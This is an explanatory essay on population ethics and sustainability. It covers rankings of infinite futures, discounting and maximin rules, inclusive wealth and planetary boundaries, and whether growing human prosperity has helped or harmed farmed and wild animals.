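If humanity might last for ever, treating every generation equally causes a mathematical problem as well as a practical one. Suppose each generation has a welfare of either 0 or 1, and compare two futures:

- X: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- Y: 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

Y is better for the second generation and the same for all the others, so it seems better overall. But both totals are infinite, so we can't rank the two futures by total welfare.

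In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond proved that no ranking of infinite futures can satisfy three conditions together. The first is finite anonymity, under which swapping the welfare levels of two generations makes no difference to the ranking. The second is the strong Pareto principle, under which a change that helps one generation and harms none is an improvement. The third is continuity, which rules out reversals in the ranking when welfare levels change very slightly.

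Giving up continuity helps only partly. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no rule that gives each future a numerical score can satisfy the first two conditions, even if welfare has only two possible levels. Lars-Gunnar Svensson had shown in 1980 that a ranking without scores can satisfy both, but his proof gives no method for comparing two particular futures.

Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, ask how far one must weaken the Pareto principle to get a score. Their version applies only if a change harms no generation and helps all but a finite number of them. They prove that a score can satisfy this principle and finite anonymity if and only if every set of possible welfare levels has a highest or a lowest member. Whole numbers from 1 upwards pass this test, because any set of them has a lowest member. A continuous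 scale from 0 to 1 fails, because one can pick levels that get ever closer to 0 in one direction and to 1 in the other without reaching either. On such a scale, no ranking that satisfies both conditions can be constructed explicitly.

The result is useful because it shows that the stronger principle rules out no more cases than a weaker one, which applies only when every generation gains. An earlier theorem had reached the same dividing line for the weaker principle. When welfare levels are whole numbers, Dubey and Laguzzi's score ranks a future higher if fewer generations are at the lowest level. If the numbers are equal, it compares the next level up. But once infinitely many generations are at some level, the score ignores generations at higher levels. A future that alternates between 1 and 100 forever gets the same score as one in which every generation is at 1. The score treats generations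 equally in a sense, but ranking futures this way is very different from maximising total welfare.

A defender of maximising total welfare can reply that humanity will almost certainly have a finite future. If the risk of extinction never falls below some positive level and welfare per century has an upper limit, the expected total is also finite. The theorems are a serious difficulty only for someone who gives some probability to an endless future.

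### Other ways to protect later generations

Someone who finds these results troubling, or dislikes letting consumption collapse, could choose a different rule. The table shows three generations on three invented paths. Two of the rules reduce the weight of welfare by a fifth at each step, one in order of date and the other from the worst off to the best off.

| Rule | Falling: 30, 20, 10 | Level: 19, 19, 19 | Rising: 10, 20, 30 |
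|---|---|---|---|
| Total | **60** | 57 | **60** |
| Discounted by date | **52.4** | 46.4 | 45.2 |
| Worst-off generation (maximin) | 10 | **19** | 10 |
| Discounted by rank | 45.2 | **46.4** | 45.2 |

The total is indifferent between falling and rising welfare. Discounting by date favours the falling path, which is the least sustainable.

Maximin makes the worst-off generation as well off as possible, and Solow used it to derive constant consumption. But it can keep a poor society poor. It would forbid the first generation from giving up one unit even if that made all later generations ten times richer.

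Rawls saw this problem, so he proposed a principle of just savings for later generations. He imagines people choosing how much each generation should save without knowing which one they belong to. They choose a rate that they would want earlier generations to have followed. Generations save until their successors can maintain just institutions, and after that each generation only has to preserve those institutions. This avoids both the extreme saving that Mogensen describes and permanent poverty. But it gives little guidance on how much oil or forest to leave, because a just society could manage with various amounts of either.

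Graciela Chichilnisky proposed in the 1990s that the choice should not depend only on welfare in the present or only on welfare in the distant future. Her rule adds a discounted sum of welfare to a separate term for the level that welfare approaches in the very long run. This gives people a reason to preserve a forest that ordinary discounting would have them cut down. But the rule may leave a planner with no best plan. If people cut heavily now and let the forest recover later, delaying the recovery by a year raises the discounted sum and leaves the long-run level unchanged. The same is true of each further year of delay, so the planner always has a reason to wait longer.

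Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber's rule discounts by rank, giving less weight to better-off generations regardless of when they live. When welfare is rising, this works like ordinary discounting, because later generations are better off. When welfare is falling, later generations get more weight because they are worse off. In the Dasgupta–Heal–Solow model, consumption under this rule may grow for a while and then stay level, but it doesn't decline. This makes the rule the most attractive of these for anyone who wants growth without a later collapse. Its drawback is that a person's welfare can count for less merely because other generations are worse off, which a strict utilitarian won't accept.

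### Weak and strong sustainability

Weak sustainability requires people to maintain the total value of their capital, whatever mixture of machines, skills and nature it contains. Hartwick's rule is a version of this, since it lets people run down a resource if they build enough capital to replace it. Strong sustainability requires them to maintain certain natural stocks separately, because nothing else can replace what those stocks provide.

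The disagreement is partly about production. Suppose each unit of a mineral allows at most 10 units of output, however many machines people have. A stock of 1,000 units can then produce only 10,000 units of output in total. Sharing that equally among infinitely many years leaves nothing for each year, and investing the rent doesn't help. Which model is right depends on the resource. Engineers have found substitutes for many metals and fuels, but nobody has a substitute for a stable climate or for all the soil that grows food.

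The Dasgupta Review treats nature as one asset among several. Natural capital consists of ecosystems, species, soils, minerals and other natural stocks that yield benefits over time. The Review adds it to produced capital and to human capital, such as education and health, to get inclusive wealth:

W = p(K)K + p(H)H + p(N)N.

Each p is an accounting price, the amount that one more unit of the asset would add to human well-being over time. It may be very different from the market price, which is often zero for clean air or pollinating insects. If the accounting prices are right, a small change raises well-being across the generations exactly when it raises W. Gross domestic product can't show whether a change does this, because it measures a year's output and leaves out changes in the stocks.

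According to the Review, the world had twice as much produced capital per person in 2014 as in 1992 and about 13% more human capital, but nearly 40% less natural capital. Whether people became richer overall depends on the accounting prices used to value each kind of capital. If each was worth 100 at the start, their sum rose from 300 to about 373. If natural capital was worth four times as much, the sum fell from 600 to about 553. Nobody can observe accounting prices directly, so inclusive wealth works better as a definition of sustainability than as a way to measure it.

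The accounting approach can allow for strong sustainability, because the price of an irreplaceable stock can rise enormously as it runs low. Freeman and Groom recommend assuming by default that the value of ecosystem services rises with income, instead of giving environmental projects a lower discount rate. For irreplaceable things, they suggest setting a conservation target and using the cost of meeting it as the price. This is sensible for a finance ministry, but the target then comes from politics and law, and a price derived from the target can't justify it.

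### A species with no human use

If the aim is to maximise human welfare, an asset's accounting price measures only what the asset does for people. The beggar's-tick, Rolston's example of a rare weed that people might be glad to lose, would have a price of zero if nobody used it, enjoyed it or cared about it, and no useful species needed it. Its extinction would then leave inclusive wealth unchanged.

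A planner who counts only human welfare can still have a reason to save the plant, because it might turn out to be useful. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the plant will yield a drug worth £1 billion, it is worth spending up to £100,000 to keep that possibility open. Extinction is irreversible, so Freeman and Groom recommend valuing such options directly rather than relying on discounting. But this reason to protect the plant would disappear if botanists studied it thoroughly and found no use for it.

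Including all sentient beings in the total would add a reason to protect a frog that has a good life but is of no use to people, though it would add no such reason for a plant. Strong sustainability may not protect every species either, because it can require people to keep an ecosystem working without requiring them to keep every species in it.

### Planetary boundaries

The best-known attempt to set physical limits on resource use is the planetary boundaries framework, introduced by Johan Rockström and colleagues in 2009. It covers nine processes that keep the Earth in roughly the state it has been in for the past 11,000 years, when farming and cities developed. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) finds that people have crossed seven of the nine boundaries and all seven breaches are larger than ever before. Only the ozone layer and the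 global level of aerosols, tiny airborne particles, are within the safe range, and both have improved over the past decade.

Globaia's *A Living Planet* (2026) gives the latest readings, some of which appear here beside the boundaries.

| Measure | Boundary | 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 350 | 426 |
| Extinctions per million species a year | 10 | 100 |
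| Share of plant growth that people take | 10% | 21% |
| Forest remaining (share of original area) | 75% | 64% |
| Nitrogen added by people (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 165 |

These figures are strong evidence that people are running down natural capital, but they don't by themselves show that total human welfare will fall. The framework sets its limits on physical grounds and doesn't measure what people gain by crossing them. Nitrogen fertiliser, for example, pollutes rivers but also feeds billions of people.

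Some ecologists reject the planetary boundaries framework, at least for biodiversity. Montoya et al. (2018) argue that it adds nothing to the understanding of threats to living things, has no supporting evidence and is too vague for land managers. They object especially to the idea of a global tipping point, beyond which the loss of species would suddenly transform the planet. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017) replies that the framework's developers never claimed biodiversity had one. The developers assume that most of the processes have no global threshold, and they set the boundary short of the threshold where one probably exists.

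This answers the objection about tipping points but makes the exact numbers harder to defend. If risk rises gradually, setting a limit means judging how much risk is acceptable. Jessica Weinkle, writing in the *Breakthrough Journal*, calls the framework arbitrary for a similar reason. She also objects that it mixes regional problems with global ones and presents a moral view of development as if it were technical. Her point about scale is strong for nitrogen, because a tonne of fertiliser may ruin one lake and do little harm elsewhere, but weaker for carbon dioxide, which warms the whole planet wherever people emit it.

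A planner who wants to maximise total human welfare could still use the boundaries as warnings, and require stronger evidence for crossing one than for staying within it. The boundary for extinctions would then protect many species that have no known human use. Under that boundary, the loss of the beggar's-tick counts the same as the loss of a species that feeds millions, because nobody yet knows which losses an ecosystem will survive.

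## Whether human prosperity has helped or harmed other species

History is an indirect test of Norton's hypothesis that long-run human interests converge with nature's. Since 1850 the human population has grown more than sixfold and most people have become much richer, so there is plenty of evidence about how prosperity has affected other animals. The test is indirect because people may have pursued short-term gains instead of the long-run interests Norton meant.

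### Meat and income

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, almost eleven for every person. The figure comes from Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The number rose by 1.85% in a year, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most of the animals were chickens, and the 4.2 billion ducks outnumbered the pigs, sheep and cows combined.

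The true total is higher because some countries report incomplete figures. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that the count also leaves out the male chicks that the egg industry kills. FAO records fish by weight, so nobody knows exactly how many die. Fish farms overtook wild fisheries by weight in 2013 and are still growing.

Rising incomes explain much of this growth. *Is there an Animal Food Kuznets Curve, and does it matter?* (2025) compares diets and incomes in 79 countries between 1991 and 2018. People eat more meat protein as their country's income rises to about $43,000 a head, then less as it rises further. Most people live in countries far below that level. The decline is also so slow that, on the study's curve, people in a country at $60,000 a head would still eat as much meat protein as people in a country at about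 $26,000.

People can eat less meat and still cause more animals to be killed. One steer yields over a hundred times as much meat as a chicken, so a family that replaces beef with chicken causes many more deaths. World diets have shifted towards poultry. osna.fm's *Global Meat Consumption Soars* reports FAO figures showing that the poultry supply per person rose from under 3 kilograms in 1961 to 17 in 2022, while beef stayed roughly level.

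Growth in meat consumption will probably slow. The OECD's *Meat*, a chapter of its agricultural outlook for 2026–2035, projects a rise of only 0.7 kilograms per person over the decade. Because the population will also grow, that still means 12% more meat in total, according to 3tres3's *Global meat consumption growth to slow over next decade* (2026). Poorer countries have the most room to increase consumption. Animal products supply 23% of the protein in African diets and 62% in European ones, according to FAO's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023*. More milk, eggs and meat could greatly improve the health of people who now eat badly, and a planner who maximises human welfare would have good reason to welcome that.

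### Wild animals

Treich cites an estimate that animal farming takes up about 80% of the world's agricultural land. Habitat loss from farming is the main cause of extinctions. Estimates of how wildlife has changed differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Finding | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight of wild mammals | Down from about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s to about 60 million | Birds, fish and insects, and how well any animal lives |
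| Recorded extinctions | Just under 700 vertebrate species in about 520 years | Species nobody had studied, and species that survive in tiny numbers |
| Average change in monitored populations | Down 73% between 1970 and 2020 | The total number of animals |

The figure for mammals today comes from the Weizmann Institute, the extinctions from *Circling the drain*, and the average change from WWF's 2024 report.

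Counting only extinctions would miss most of the loss of marine mammals since the 1850s. Greenspoon and colleagues (2025), in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, estimate that the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70%, mainly because people hunted the largest whales. Only about 2% of marine mammal species died out in that time.

Over the same period, the combined weight of people and domesticated mammals rose from about 200 million to 1,100 million tonnes. Humans now make up 36% of the weight of all mammals, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Bar-On and colleagues' widely quoted 2018 study put the wild share at 4%. Poultry also outweigh wild birds, probably by more than two to one, though estimates of wild birds' weight range from 5 to 24 million tonnes.

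People were reducing wildlife long before they were rich. The total weight of wild land mammals has fallen by about 85% over the past 100,000 years, and much of that loss came before modern industry. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out that the starting figure is very uncertain. But even the more recent estimates make it hard to argue that growing human prosperity has so far been good for wild mammals as species.

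### What has improved

Some species have recovered after people stopped killing them. Nautilus reports that the total weight of marine mammals began to recover after the International Whaling Commission's 1986 moratorium on commercial whaling. In 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the green turtle from "endangered" to "least concern", after decades in which conservationists protected its nesting beaches and fishing crews caught fewer turtles by accident. Richer societies can more easily afford such measures, and they have substitutes for whale oil.

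Better farming could help many more species. Ritchie (2021) argues that people can now, for the first time, grow enough food on a shrinking area of land. The recent record is mixed. FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) reports that world cereal production rose by 27% between 2010 and 2024, mainly because of higher yields, but that the harvested area of the main crops also grew by 197 million hectares, or about 15%. Part of that increase may come from farmers harvesting the same fields twice a year, since each harvest adds to the total area. But soya and palm oil spread mainly onto additional land.

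Higher yields don't automatically spare land, because they make food cheaper and people then buy more of it, including meat. Farmers feed about 35% of the world's cereals to animals. Intensive farming can also help wild animals at the expense of farmed ones. A shed of fast-growing chickens needs less land than a free-range flock producing the same amount of meat, so a planner who judged farms by how much forest they saved might choose the shed.

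Welfare laws have improved conditions in some of these sheds. The European Union banned barren battery cages for hens in 2012, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in tight confinement. But the European Commission missed its 2023 deadline for proposing an end to all cages. These laws mostly apply in rich regions, while meat consumption is growing fastest elsewhere. Mishra (2025) reports a projection that people in lower-middle-income countries will eat 24% more animal products per person by 2034.

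Alternatives to meat have made less difference so far. In 2020 Singapore approved the sale of chicken grown from cells, and the United States followed in 2023, but companies still produce very little of it, and Italy and several American states have banned it. American shops sold less plant-based meat in 2024 than in 2021. If these products became cheaper and tastier than meat, they could do more than appeals to conscience have done to keep animal farming from growing as people get richer.

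### Policies that help people and animals

Treich sorts policies by whether they benefit both humans and animals or benefit one at the expense of the other. The table applies his examples to three groups.

| Policy | People | Species and ecosystems | Individual animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting blue whales | Gain | Gain | Whales gain |
| Eating less meat | Gain in health and climate, lose some pleasure | Gain | Fewer farm animals suffer |
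| Returning wolves | Visitors gain, some farmers lose | Gain | Elk lose |
| Eradicating invasive species | Usually gain | Native species gain | The invaders suffer and die |

The Dasgupta Review uses blue whales to show how far self-interest can go in protecting a species. In the model it describes, whalers earn most over the long run if they let the population recover, so protection makes sense even to someone who values whales only for their meat and oil. The Review adds that people's pleasure in knowing that whales exist strengthens the case. Treich points out that these two benefits don't simply add up, because a whale sold for meat is no longer alive for people to treasure. Protecting whales may also conflict with the interests of krill, since a blue whale eats millions of them a day. If krill can feel anything, a planner who counts all sentient beings would have to consider them too.

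Conflict over invasive species can also defeat conservation. When Italian authorities tried to eradicate a population of foreign squirrels, animal groups sued, and the case lasted so long that the squirrels became too numerous to remove. Treich concludes that officials should consider animal welfare from the start, which in this case might have produced a gentler plan that the groups could accept. But delaying a cull can also be cruel, because officials may later have to kill many thousands of animals instead of a few hundred.

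The case for eating less meat is the strongest evidence that human and animal interests can converge. People in the European Union eat about 82 grams of protein a day, but an average adult needs only 46 to 56, so most of them could eat less meat and still get enough protein. Switching the world to plant-based diets could reduce the land used for food by about three-quarters. Yet people have mostly eaten more meat as they have become richer. Prosperity alone is therefore unlikely to help animals, even where their interests converge with those of humans.

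### Adding animals to cost–benefit analysis

In 2023, Mark Budolfson, Bob Fischer and Noah Scovronick proposed in *Science* that governments count animals' welfare directly when they compare policies. Their approach puts animal and human welfare on a common scale, adjusted for how much each species can feel. One possible adjustment uses neuron counts. Treich reports that Budolfson and Spears used this method to estimate that a year of human life is worth about 344 years of a mammal's life or 10,700 years of a fish's.

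In 2023, the economists Kevin Kuruc and Jonathan McFadden added farm animals to a model of the climate and the world economy. They found that animal farming has very large social costs, and that harm to the animals makes up far more of these costs than climate change does. This result depends on their assumption that the animals' lives are worse than not existing.

A rough calculation shows how large the cost of a chicken's suffering can be. Suppose a chicken lives for six weeks, on average a quarter of the way from neutral to the worst a chicken can feel, and a government values a year of healthy human life at $100,000. Using Fischer's median estimate that a chicken's welfare range is about a third of a human's, its suffering costs about $950. A chicken has about 1/390 as many neurons as a person, so weighting by neurons reduces the cost to about $7, which is still roughly the supermarket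 price of a chicken.

But if the chicken's life is as far above neutral as it is below neutral in this calculation, the cost becomes an equal benefit, and the government should subsidise chicken. Romain Espinosa and Treich proved a more general result in 2021 by extending Blackorby and Donaldson's model of people who eat animals. Giving animals more weight increases the best amount of meat if the animals' lives are good, and reduces it if their lives are bad. So a planner needs to know whether a chicken's life is worth living before deciding how much it counts.

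### Whether farming benefits the animals it creates

Some people defend eating meat by arguing that farm animals would otherwise never have lived. The British writer Leslie Stephen claimed in 1896 that the pig "has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". Henry Salt, a campaigner for animal rights, replied that only a pig that already exists can have interests, so nobody does a pig a favour by creating it. He added that the same reasoning would justify breeding human beings for profit as long as their lives were fairly happy.

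Singer agreed with Salt in 1975 but later changed his mind, partly because of Parfit's work on the non-identity problem. People who, like Narveson, are neutral about creating happy lives can use Salt's reply, but those who hold the total view and want a large human population because each good life adds value cannot. They have to accept that creating a happy pig also adds value, unless they count only humans.

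The argument then depends on how farm animals live. F. Bailey Norwood, an American agricultural economist, rated their welfare on a scale from −10 to 10. He gave beef cattle 6 and chickens raised for meat 3, but pigs −2 and caged hens −8. These are one expert's judgements, and Browning and Veit disagree about the meat chickens. In a survey by Espinosa and Treich, frequent meat eaters and experts on farm animals were both more likely to believe that farm animals' lives were worth living. The experts may know more, but the meat eaters have a motive to believe this.

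The argument is strongest for beef cattle, but they need a lot of land, and their pasture may replace wild animals whose lives were also good. Even if all farm animals had good lives, producing meat would be an odd way to create happiness, since farmers kill most chickens within weeks. Someone who wanted to add happy animals to the world could instead keep O'Brien's mice and let them live out their natural lives.

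### Whether animal suffering cancels the human gains

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Better Futures* that animal suffering on farms may cancel the gains in human welfare, which would make the world no better now than it was centuries ago. They are comparing the balance of good and bad at each time, not the prospects for the future. They don't state how much weight animals would need for this to be true, but one can work it out.

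Suppose that prosperity has raised the welfare of each of today's 8.2 billion people by 0.3, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is the average welfare of a person in full health. The total gain is about 2.5 billion units a year. According to figures from Thornton (2019), about 19 billion chickens and 1 billion pigs are alive at any one time. The table shows how bad these animals' lives must be to cancel the human gain. It leaves out cows and sheep, whose lives may be better.

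| Weights | Animals | Loss if all were at their worst (billions of units a year) | Average needed to cancel the human gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer's median estimates | Chickens and pigs | 6.8 | 36% of the way to the worst |
| Fischer's median estimates | Chickens, pigs and 90 billion farmed fish | 13.1 | 19% of the way to the worst |
| Fischer's 5th-percentile estimates | Chickens and pigs | 0.04 | Impossible |
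| Neuron counts | Chickens and pigs | 0.07 | Impossible |

The row with fish assumes that each farmed fish lives for about a year and has 7% of a human's welfare range, a figure between Fischer's medians for salmon and carp.

If every chicken and pig had the same moral weight and lived halfway between neutral and its worst possible welfare, each would need about a quarter of a person's weight for their suffering to cancel the human gain. Fischer's median estimates for both species are higher than that, so on those estimates it is plausible that the suffering outweighs the gain. With weights based on neuron counts, the suffering falls far short of the gain. Even if all these animals lived at their worst and suffering counted ten times as much as happiness, the top of MacAskill's range, their suffering would cancel less than a third of the gain.

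The human gain is also larger on the total view, because more people are alive. If a billion people once lived at a welfare level of 0.2 and 8.2 billion now live at 0.5, total human welfare has risen by 3.9 billion units a year. On Fischer's medians, chickens and pigs would have to live, on average, 57% of the way to their worst possible welfare to cancel this gain.

MacAskill also used neuron counts in his earlier book, "What We Owe the Future" (2022), to calculate that humans outweigh all farmed animals by about thirty to one. He treated the method as a rough guide and didn't conclude that the animals' suffering was unimportant. The two books therefore differ more about how much a chicken might be able to feel than about how farm animals live.

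### Whether wild lives are good

Clearing a forest harms the animals in it, which may burn, starve or lose their young. It also prevents all the animals that would have lived there later from existing. If the aim is to maximise the welfare of all sentient beings, this larger effect is a loss only if those animals' lives would have been good on balance.

The philosopher Oscar Horta argues that most of these lives would have been bad, because in many species nearly all the young die soon after birth, often by starving or being eaten. An animal that lives for only a few hours has little time for pleasures that could make up for a painful death. This argument is strongest for animals that can already feel when they die. If most young fish die before they can suffer, their deaths add little to total suffering.

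Ng reached a similar conclusion in 1995 with a model of evolution. Enjoyment and suffering motivate animals, but strong feelings use energy. He argued that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment because far more animals fail to breed than succeed. In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff found an error in the mathematics, and in the corrected model either suffering or enjoyment could be greater.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose an animal has a chance p of success, which brings enjoyment E, and otherwise fails, which brings suffering S. The difference between success and failure, E + S, must be large enough to motivate it. If the energy cost of a feeling rises with the square of its intensity, the average cost is

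pE² + (1 − p)S².

Let p be the share of animals that succeed, E the enjoyment from each success and S the suffering from each failure. If this cost rises with the square of intensity, it is lowest for a given E + S when pE = (1 − p)S, so total enjoyment equals total suffering however many animals fail. If only one in a hundred succeeds, for example, the cost is lowest when each failure hurts only slightly and each success feels very good. But if the cost rises with the cube of intensity, total suffering in the same species is about ten times total enjoyment. If it rises more slowly than the square, total enjoyment is greater than total suffering. Nobody has measured how this cost rises in any wild animal.

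Browning and Veit think that writers on wild animals have paid too much attention to death and too little to ordinary life, which may include play, company, exploration and good meals. They don't claim to have shown that most wild lives are good. They argue that intuitions can support either view, and that scientists need to develop ways to measure welfare in the wild. This is the most convincing position on current evidence, though it leaves planners not knowing whether most wild lives are good.

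MacAskill finds it plausible, though uncertain, that the average wild animal's life is worse than never living. He accepts the unsettling implication that, if so, humanity's expansion has been good for wild animals because it has prevented so many of them from living. The figures for mammals aren't enough to tell whether he is right, since most wild vertebrates are fish, and people affect fish populations in complicated ways. For example, catching large fish may leave more small ones alive.

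Clearing a forest is hard to reverse, which is a reason to leave it standing until people know more. Someone who agrees with Horta can reply that each year of waiting allows more suffering. But clearing the forest would destroy things that many people value apart from animal welfare, and the new farmland might well feed more chickens.
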